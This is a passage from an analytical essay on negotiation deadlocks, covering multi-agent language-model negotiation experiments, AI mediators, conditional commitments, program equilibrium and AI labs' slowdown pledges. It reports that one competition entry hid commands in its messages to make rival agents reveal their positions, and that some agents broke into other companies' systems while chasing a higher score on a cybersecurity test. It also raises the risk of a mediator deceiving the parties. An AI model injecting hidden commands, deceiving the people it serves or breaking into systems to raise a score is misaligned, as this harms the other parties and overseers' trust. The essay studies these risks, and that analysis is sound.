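*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a multilateral conference. Five agents represented the parties to a development project and had to settle five issues with four options each, which gives 1,024 possible packages. They had up to 15 rounds, and a package passed if four of the five accepted it. One agent's secret goal was for the talks to fail. In the main version, two of the other four were "hard bargainers", instructed to hold out for more than their minimum until they had evidence that nobody would offer more. The same five agents played 20 games in a row, each over a new project, and the researchers ran ten such series under each condition.

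Every game contained packages that all four honest parties could accept, usually nine or ten. Without a record of trust, however, agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash reached agreement in only 47 per cent of games, and those using Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5 per cent.

In other conditions, the agents scored each other's trustworthiness after every game and carried the scores into the next. They usually identified the saboteur within five games. The table shows what happened when agents chose their own criteria for trust. The version with one hard bargainer used different payoffs, so the two versions are not directly comparable.

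| Model and version | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and advice on using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |

Scores alone produced no statistically significant improvement in any condition. The voting rule explains this, because once the saboteur votes against a package, the other four parties must all accept it for it to pass, so each of them has a veto. In about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed games with trust scores, at least one proposal would have satisfied every honest party but failed because a single hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting it. For Grok, the share was at most 48 per cent. These agents had usually identified the saboteur correctly, but they recognised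 in less than 1 per cent of cases that their own vote would decide the outcome. Some reasoned that it was too early to settle, and others that the proposal would fail anyway.

Advice on how to use the scores helped Grok considerably when the scores were informative, but the same advice did not produce the gain when every party received the same neutral score. With Gemini and two hard bargainers, the advice changed nothing. The failures therefore came from the combination of an instruction to hold out, a rule that let one holdout block a deal, and a model that failed to detect when it had become that holdout.

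Agents that almost always reach agreement can still leave their principals worse off than a deadlock would. Without trust scores, GPT-5.4 Mini with its reasoning switched off agreed in 99.5 per cent of games, but in about two thirds of them at least one party accepted less than its own minimum.

### An agent that may not go first

An agent's instructions may forbid it to meet the other side's demand. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) studied sales agents trying to get a meeting with a scripted investment executive. The executive demanded that the agents handle a confidentiality agreement through a link, which their rules prohibited. The agents politely declined, and the conversation stalled.

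The study had 30 runs, five for each of six set-ups. Fifteen of them led to this deadlock. In five of those, the agents had no recovery routine and never got the meeting. In the other ten, a simple program detected the link, erased the agents' record of the conversation and arranged a new message, and the agents got the meeting every time. In five of these ten runs, a language model first wrote the message, but its text failed an automatic check each time, so the program sent a prepared one instead.

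The score of ten out of ten is less impressive than it looks, because the designers knew the executive's acceptance rules and wrote the prepared message to satisfy them. The runs without recovery also ended as soon as the program detected the deadlock, so those agents had no chance to try anything else. Erasing the conversation probably made no difference, because the executive judged only the message it received. The experiment does show that a program can reliably recognise a deadlock, which MiCRO could not do. Escaping the deadlock was easy because the executive would accept something other than what it had demanded, which a government with a real precondition may not do.

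Suppose two principals each tell their own agent not to concede first. The agents can accept only plans that both instructions allow, so the exact wording of those instructions matters.

| Plan | Both told "do not concede first" | Both told "concede only after they have" |
|---|---|---|
| A concedes, then B | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| B concedes, then A | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Both concede at the same moment | Allowed | Not allowed |
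| A third party collects both concessions, then releases them | Allowed | Not allowed |

A more capable agent can search the permitted plans faster and may notice that the milder wording leaves room for escrow, but it can't add a plan that its principal has ruled out. Under the stricter wording, no plan fits both agents' instructions, so they stay deadlocked like their principals however well they reason. The same may be true under the milder wording if the concessions can't be made simultaneously or held in escrow. An agent could get a deal by breaking its instructions, but its principal could then disown the deal, and other governments would learn not to rely on such agents' promises.

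A capable agent can still report to its principal that the two sides' instructions rule out every deal, and estimate what each side would gain by relaxing its own. In the earlier exchange, where a concession costs 2 and brings 5, it could tell its principal that going first is worthwhile if the chance that the other side is acting in good faith is above 40 per cent. The principal might still refuse because it fears losing leverage or being attacked at home.

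None of these experiments gave both sides preconditions, an order of issues to dispute or an instruction not to move first. A direct test, which appears to be missing, could use that same exchange. Three models would negotiate under three instructions: no guidance on order, a preference for the other side to go first, and a ban on going first. There would also be three protocols: concessions made one at a time, simultaneously or through escrow. Running each of the 27 combinations 100 times would take 2,700 negotiations, a small fraction of the number in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition.

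If the models' habits cause the deadlocks, results should differ between models given the same instructions. If the protocol causes them, escrow should raise the rate of agreement. When both agents are banned from conceding first and must concede one at a time, obedient agents should always fail, so any completed exchange would show that an agent had disobeyed. The researchers should also include games in which no deal benefits both sides, to check that agents don't agree to everything. A second version could have the agents argue over which of the two fishing grounds to settle first.

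### Models as mediators

A model that works for all the parties does not take instructions from any one of them. It could privately ask each of the three river states whether it would make its concession if guaranteed the one it wants. If all three said yes, the model could announce the whole exchange. Otherwise it would announce only that no exchange was available. A state that had said yes would then know that at least one of the others had refused, but not which, although with only two parties it would know. The answers would not be binding, so the states would still need a way to commit themselves.

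A language model is more useful than a questionnaire when a party's conditions are buried in long position papers, or when its officials need a conversation to work out what they want. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system for this preparatory stage, before the parties meet. Its developers compared it with a human mediator in two studies of a conflict between roommates. They intend it to complement human mediators, who are in short supply.

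Stated priorities can change during a dispute. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), human and AI mediators had access to the parties' stated priorities and decided when to intervene. The parties stated their priorities again afterwards, and the two rankings were only moderately correlated (0.58). A mediator that relies on the original list may therefore propose a package that the parties no longer want.

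Once a mediator knows the parties' priorities, finding the best packages is easy. The game designed by Sarker and colleagues has 1,024 packages and 120 possible orders for its five issues, and an ordinary computer could check all 122,880 combinations almost immediately. The agents tested by Cosentino and colleagues made poor use of what they knew, so it would be sensible to have a language model collect the priorities and a conventional program do the search. A faster search would not have changed the vote in many of the failed games in Sarker's experiment, though, because a hard bargainer rejected an acceptable package that had already been proposed.

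The best-known experiment in drafting a common text is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. One model drafted several possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system then selected a statement in a simulated election based on these predictions. The participants criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

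The Habermas Machine uses language models to draft group statements from participants' written opinions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together. The human mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to write well, not professionals. The procedure resembles the single-text method that Carter used at Camp David, except that the machine also predicts each reader's reaction. But participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement about public policy, while a government that endorses a draft treaty may have to give up territory or weapons.

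Later research has moved closer to real disputes. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) uses models to act out mediations based on real cases. *SoCRATES* (2026) tests AI mediators on scenarios adapted from actual conflicts, typically with three to five parties and with fictional names for everyone involved. The scenarios can keep features such as unequal power and links between issues. But a simulated minister has no voters or army to answer to, so success in a simulation is weak evidence that a real minister would accept the result.

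In diplomacy, machine learning has helped human mediators consult the public. In 2020 the office of the UN envoy for Yemen held an online consultation with several hundred Yemenis, using software that sorted and compared their answers as they came in. The UN mission in Libya later held similar dialogues. Helping mediators learn what people want is a much smaller role than proposing terms to governments.

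### Objections to an AI mediator

Confidentiality is the most immediate worry, because a mediator given every party's real limits is an obvious target. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, the entry that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. A company that runs the model might also keep records, or have to give them to its own government. The parties could reduce these risks by running an open model on machines they can all inspect and keeping each party's information in a separate session. Only the search program would then have access to all the priorities together. Even so, each proposal would reveal something about what the others will accept, as a human mediator's proposals do.

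Bias is easier to test in a model than in a human mediator, who cannot forget a case and hear it again with the names reversed. The parties could swap the names of the countries, or the order in which they submitted their positions, and see whether the model's draft changed. Swapping the order would expose a preference for first proposals like the one reported in *Magentic Marketplace*. But a model could pass every test of this kind and still apply a standard of fairness that one side rejects. Someone has to decide whether it should aim for equal gains, the largest total gain or the largest product of the gains, and the parties may disagree about that as strongly as they do about the agenda.

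Either the parties or the mediator can manipulate a negotiation. A party could exaggerate its priorities, like the postal worker who hid a letter. A rule that rewards honesty may not be enough to prevent this if agents speak for the parties. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which bidding one's true value was the best strategy. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials, but the other did so in only one. The mediator could push a hesitant party towards a deal by giving each side a different account of the other's position. A complete log would let an auditor catch this, but it would also contain everything the parties wanted to keep secret. They could give it to an auditor they all trust, but they would then need a human third party again.

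The objection about mandate is the hardest to answer with better software. Carter could offer aid and air bases, and Algeria could hold Iran's money. A model has nothing of its own to offer or withhold, and no government answers for its mistakes. Supporters of AI mediation can reply that many human mediators also have little power, and that a draft is useful whoever wrote it. That is a good argument for adding a model to the staff of a mediator the parties have already accepted, but a weak one for appointing the model as mediator, because under a consensus rule any party could block the appointment as easily as it could block the agenda.

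## Commitments that bind only if others commit

Parties that can't agree on a mediator can still make promises that depend on one another. A *conditional commitment* is a binding promise that takes effect only if specified other parties are bound too. Promises of the form "I will if you will" can end a circular wait, although they sound likely to cause one.

### Counting up and counting down

Suppose each of the three river states promises to make its concession if the other two make theirs. One way to work out what the promises require is to start with no state acting and add any state whose condition holds. A's condition fails because B and C are not acting, and the other two fail for the same reason, so no state has to act. The alternative is to start with all three acting and remove any state whose condition fails. No condition fails, so all three must act.

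No state breaks its word in either result, so the promises alone don't decide between a deadlock and a deal. The states also need a rule for reading the promises, and counting down gives them the deal. It never requires a state to act unless its condition holds, and the counting happens on paper before anyone opens a dam. Carrying out the concessions afterwards is a separate problem, which may need escrow.

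Counting down also works when some parties refuse. Suppose five countries are considering a joint fisheries patrol. A will join if at least one other does, B and C if at least two others do, and D only if all four others do. E refuses. Counting down removes E, and then D, which now has only three possible partners. A, B and C still have two partners each, so they go ahead. Counting up adds no one, because even A needs a partner. It would reach the same three countries if A were willing to patrol alone and B needed only one partner.

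Counting down always finds the largest group whose conditions all hold, because the members of such a group have the partners they need in every round. This assumes that extra participants never make a country less willing to join. If A will patrol exactly when B stays at home, and B will patrol exactly when A does, the assumption fails and no outcome fits both promises.

### Treaties that wait for enough members

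Many existing treaties bind a country that has ratified only after enough others have ratified too. Countries can meet this condition before any of them has carried out a concession, because it requires only that they commit.

To take effect, the Paris Agreement on climate change needed ratification by at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. China and the United States, which produced about 38 per cent between them, joined together in September 2016. India and the European Union followed within weeks, and the agreement took effect on 4 November, less than a year after negotiators adopted it. No single country could block it, because none produced more than 45 per cent of emissions.

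Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, had a similar threshold, but counted only the 1990 carbon dioxide emissions of industrialised countries. The United States, with about 36 per cent, refused to join, so Russia, with about 17 per cent, could block the treaty by itself. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would speed up its ratification of Kyoto. Russia ratified that November. When a threshold can't be met without a particular country, that country has leverage to bring other subjects into the negotiation.

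The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 gives this leverage to the 44 states listed in its annex, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The ban takes effect only after all of them ratify. China, Russia and Britain wanted a rule that would bring in India, Pakistan and Israel. India objected to being included and never signed.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, and nine of them have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position. Some of the nine are waiting for others in the group to act first. Pakistan has long tied its signature to India's, and Egypt wants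 Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty first.

Counting down can't make a treaty with this rule work, because removing one unwilling state removes all the others. A lower threshold would have let the 35 willing states on the list bind themselves, but some of them would not have wanted a ban that left out their rivals. The threshold is therefore a compromise, since one that is too high lets any member hold up the treaty and one that is too low leaves members with the burdens while others enjoy the benefits.

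The Paris Agreement was also easier to ratify because it lets each country choose its own emissions target and does not legally require the country to meet it. The United States has since left it twice. The agreement took effect quickly, which is good evidence that its threshold worked but little evidence of its effect on emissions.

### Climate pledges with conditions

In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023), Jobst Heitzig and colleagues argue that the Paris Agreement is ineffective partly because most national pledges are unconditional. A country that pledges to cut emissions regardless of what others do gives them no reason to cut their own. The agreement allows conditional pledges, but very few countries make them, and most of these pledges are too vague to have much effect.

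Heitzig and colleagues propose a mechanism in which countries make formal commitments that depend on each other's. They modeled it on the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement among American states to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote. The compact takes effect only once states with 270 electoral votes, a majority, have joined. States with 209 had joined by 2024, and none has yet had to change how it awards its votes.

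A country can pledge to cut emissions by an amount that depends on how much other countries cut, instead of pledging only whether to cut. Suppose each unit that one of three countries cuts costs that country 2 and gives each of the three a benefit of 1. No country would cut alone, because it would lose 1 on every unit. Now suppose country A promises to match the smaller of the other two countries' cuts, up to 10 units, while B makes the same promise up to 8 units and C up to 6.

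Counting down starts with cuts of 10, 8 and 6 units and lowers any cut that exceeds what its country promised. A's and B's cuts fall to 6 to match C's. With all three cutting 6 units, each country pays 12 and receives 18, for a net gain of 6. A country that files no schedule gets nothing, because the others match its cut of zero.

The first country to file a schedule takes little risk, since it owes no cuts until the others file theirs, and its offer gives them a reason to file. Heitzig and colleagues list incentives for first movers among the mechanism's advantages. They entered it in a competition in which learning programs represented the regions of a simulated world. Unlike governments, the simulated regions couldn't withdraw from a binding commitment. According to a companion essay with the same title, only systematic testing can show how well its proposals for more realistic negotiations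 would work.

### Programs that read each other

Governments that make conditional promises have to trust each other to keep them. If programs make the decisions, each program might be able to read the other's code and see what it will do.

In the exchange described earlier, each side loses 2 by making its concession and gains 5 from the other's. When the two sides decide once and at the same moment, each is better off by 2 if it refuses, whatever the other does. Both therefore refuse, and each misses a net gain of 3. Game theorists call this a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

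In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed what happens when each side instead submits a program that can read the other's code. He defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs where neither side can gain by replacing its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, illustrates this with IsMeBot, a program that cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of it. Two IsMeBots concede and gain 3 each. If one side switches to any other program, the remaining IsMeBot refuses to concede, and the side that switched gets at most 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable, even though the two sides never meet again.

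It is also fragile, as Critch points out, because IsMeBot will not cooperate with a program that differs from it by even a single irrelevant comment. Programs that two governments wrote separately would never cooperate. A better program would respond to what the other program does, however its code is written.

An obvious way to do this is to run the other program and copy its decision, but this fails if both programs work that way. The first will run the second, which will run the first again, and so on, so the two are stuck in a circular wait and neither ever finishes.

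### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz and colleagues, uses mathematical proof to avoid the endless loop that arises when two programs each run the other before deciding. Its program FairBot reasons about the other program's code instead of running it. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

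When two FairBots meet, it isn't obvious that either will find a proof, since each one's cooperation depends on the other's. The solution comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system able to express basic arithmetic. If the system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument, which has four steps:

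1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there were a proof of P, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
3. That follows from the FairBots' code, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem guarantees that the two FairBots cooperate, which is the outcome that counting down would give, even though their promises might seem to allow refusal, as the river states' promises do when they count up. The same argument works for three programs that each look for a proof that the other two will cooperate, so FairBots representing the river states could break the loop.

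No program can exploit FairBot if the formal system is sound (it proves only true statements), because FairBot then never finds a proof that a program will cooperate when that program won't. But FairBot also cooperates with programs that would concede whatever it did. Barasz and colleagues describe a PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but takes advantage of a program that always concedes. A party that makes an unconditional first concession to PrudentBot therefore gets nothing in return.

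The version of FairBot that Barasz and colleagues describe may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, and showed that these programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

Caspar Oesterheld found another way to avoid the loop in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its decision. Two such programs keep running each other until one cooperates immediately, after about 20 levels on average, and every level above then copies that decision. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that always refuses gets 5 per cent of 5, or 0.25, on average, while one that always concedes gets 3.

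*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that governments don't all need to use the same kind of program, so they can avoid arguing about which kind to choose. Oesterheld's program and a proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other, and neither side gains by switching to another program.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Ehud Kalai and colleagues, proved a more general result. In any two-player game, voluntary conditional commitments can support every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022), by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, extended this idea to private information. A program can make revealing its secret conditional on the other program revealing its own and not misusing what it learns. Hidden costs kept the states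 in Fearon's model waiting, so verified disclosure could remove a cause of long standoffs.

### What the code leaves out

These results assume that the program a side shows is the one that decides, and that nobody can overrule it. Otherwise, a government could display a FairBot, wait for the other side to concede and then switch its own program off. A smart contract can prevent this for digital assets, but people control dams and armies, and they can ignore the program's decision. The other side then needs to know how those people will behave, which it can't learn from the code.

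Most current AI agents are also unsuited to this kind of proof. A language model consists of billions of numbers whose effects nobody can fully predict, so a FairBot that inspected one would usually find no proof and would refuse. Engineers could let the model handle the discussion and have a short, readable program make the final commitment, so that the proof would have to cover only that program.

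Kalai's theorem also raises the question of which outcome the sides should choose. In the exchange, the two programs could agree to concede every time and gain 3 each. But A could instead submit a program that concedes 45 per cent of the time if B always concedes, and never concedes otherwise. If B always concedes, A gets 5 − 0.9 = 4.1 and B gets 2.25 − 2 = 0.25. That is more than B would get by refusing, so accepting is its best reply to A's program. B could submit the same program with the roles reversed. Conditional commitments can stabilise any of these outcomes, and the parties may disagree about which they want.

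### Racing to commit

B accepts the bad bargain only because A committed first. If both submit the tough program, each faces a program that doesn't always concede, so both refuse and get nothing. This is the basis of *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo about agents that judge every choice by its consequences.

The argument is that an agent that learns of a firm commitment will adapt to it, because refusing would leave it worse off. Other agents can foresee this and benefit from committing first. The agent can foresee that too, so it tries to commit even earlier. But the earlier it commits, the less it knows about what the others want or have already done. Eventually two agents may commit to incompatible demands that neither would have chosen after more thought.

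In the exchange, suppose A thinks B is still undecided with probability s. Otherwise B has already committed to an even split and will reject the tough offer. The tough program then gives A 4.1 × s on average, while an even split gives it 3 for certain, so A should be tough if s is above about 73 per cent. If both agents can commit within seconds of starting to bargain, each may well believe that it is early enough to find the other undecided.

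A commitment race is also a sequencing dispute, but the agents each try to make the first binding demand, whereas Washington and Tehran each refused to make the first concession. Leaders who publicly announce preconditions are in a slower version of the same race. Unlike a program that can't change its own commitment, they can sometimes back down, though doing so hurts them politically.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, suggests that AI systems might make believable promises by handing decisions to other agents whose instructions anyone can audit. It says the systems could use those promises to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma or to lock in demands that can't all be met.

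### Ways to avoid a collision

One reply is that any agent intelligent enough to be dangerous could also avoid such a trap. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent could resist pressure by refusing to model its rival before making its own commitment. A note added in April 2025 reports a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The remaining claim is only that the proposed solution can stop a slight overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. Intelligence alone is also a weak defence, because agents can gain an advantage in the race by committing before they have thought.

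An agent can also deter tough demands by announcing in advance that it will sometimes refuse them. Suppose B will always accept an even split but will accept the tough program only 70 per cent of the time. A then expects 0.7 × 4.1 = 2.87 from being tough, which is less than the 3 it would get from an even split. If A is tough anyway, B loses less than 0.1 on average by sometimes refusing. Refusals can be rare if the two sides differ only slightly about what is fair. B need refuse a demand for 3.2, for example, only about 7 per cent of the time. B must still announce its policy early enough for A to know it before committing. The sides also need roughly similar ideas of fairness, which Washington and Tehran plainly did not have.

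A mandatory delay would give agents time to notice a clash. Each commitment could stay provisional for, say, 30 days, after which its owner could confirm or withdraw it depending on what the others had decided. Two agents with tough programs could then back down. They might instead race to confirm first, so the protocol would also need rules for the end of the delay. Someone would also have to enforce the delay, which is difficult if an agent can bind itself in private and then reveal the result.

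In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed making collisions less harmful. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. They call theirs safe because the principals don't have to predict how their agents will bargain.

Suppose two states send agents to bargain over a gas field. If the agents commit to incompatible demands, the states' navies fight and each state loses 10. The states agree beforehand that incompatible demands will instead close the field for a year, in which case each loses 2. If the agents bargain exactly as they would have without the agreement, each state loses 8 less when their demands are incompatible and is no worse off when they aren't. The states can therefore accept this change without knowing how likely incompatible demands are.

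Keeping the agents' behaviour the same is difficult, because an agent that knows a clash would now do less harm may make bolder demands. If this raised the chance of a clash from 10 to 60 per cent, each state's expected loss would rise from 1 to 1.2, and the agreement would leave both worse off. The states must therefore instruct their agents to treat the closure of the field like a naval battle. A designer might be able to program an agent to do this, but a minister would find it hard to fear a closed gas field as much as a war. The agreement also does not decide who gets the gas, so the agents can still race.

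### A pledge to slow down

AI developers face a sequencing dispute of their own. Many of their leaders say they want more time to make the technology safe, but a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a one-sentence conditional pledge on this problem. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI.

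| Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "If such systems existed" | Who will build the systems for verifying a slowdown, and when they will be good enough |
| "we expect that we would" | Whether this is a promise or a prediction |
| "slow down or temporarily pause" | How much, and for how long |
| "other developers at or near the frontier" | Which companies count, and whether all of them must take part |
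| "also did so" | Whether the others must already have slowed down or only promised to |
| "in a verifiable manner" | Who does the checking |

Suppose every leading developer published a promise to slow down if the others did so. If we assume at the start that nobody has slowed down, no developer's condition is met, so nobody slows down. If we assume instead that they all slow down, every condition is met and the promises are consistent with them all slowing down together. The wording leans towards the first reading, because "did so" refers to what the other companies do, not what they have promised. A treaty threshold avoids this problem by counting ratifications.

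Anthropic recognises much of what is missing, and says in the same essay that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. It also acknowledges that one company could pause immediately, but argues that this would mostly change which company was ahead. The sentence is best read as what Anthropic would be willing to negotiate, since no other company could rely on it as a commitment.

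A version that others could rely on would name the companies, the limit, the inspector and a date. For example, each company might promise to keep its training runs below a stated size from 1 March, provided that every company on a list has signed the same text by then. The condition would depend only on signatures, so no company would have to slow down before all of them had signed. A longer list would make the deal more likely to fail, though, because any company on it could block the deal, just as any of the 44 listed states can keep the test ban treaty from taking effect.

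The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, says that Anthropic will aim to follow its own recommendations for the whole industry when it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". This condition, too, depends on what others are already doing. The first version, from 2023, was much less conditional. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

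Anthropic's reason for the change was that if a careful company paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a fair point about the total risk. But the five-country patrol shows the problem with removing unconditional commitments, since counting up can't begin unless somebody is willing to go first. The company can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, although competitors can't rely on it to do so.

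By the summer, the problem had become more pressing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) appeared after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. If the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma is right, a pledge isn't enough by itself, because each company would prefer to keep racing while the others slowed down, but reliable inspection can change that.

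Suppose a slowdown by everyone is worth 3 to each company, a race is worth 0, and a company that secretly races while the others slow down gets 5. If the others detect the secret racing with probability v and start racing again, the company expects 5(1 − v), so it does better by slowing down too if v is above 40 per cent. If a secret lead were worth 30, v would have to be above 90 per cent. Anthropic's essay suggests that the higher figure is closer to reality, since it describes the incentive to cheat quietly as enormous and notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

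Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed three steps that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed Anthropic unconditionally to the first, which gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The other two, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments, require others to take part. He wrote that the steps did not have to happen strictly in order.

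It made sense to begin with inspection because a company that lets in evaluators gives up some secrecy but not its lead. Inspection also removes one reason for competitors to wait, since they can find out whether the company is keeping to any limit it accepts. By November Anthropic had started working with such evaluators, and a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The word "pause" in the June pledge therefore means less than it did, although he still wanted to slow development down.

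OpenAI emphasised governments more from the start. In June it argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarises OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying in September that the company would if necessary hold back on its own from building larger systems, but could not solve the problem alone. The promise to hold back is unconditional, though "if necessary" lets OpenAI decide when it applies. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

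The companies can't complete the deal by themselves. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. But Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. An agreement signed only by American companies might therefore not satisfy Washington, while one that included Chinese companies would also need Beijing's consent.
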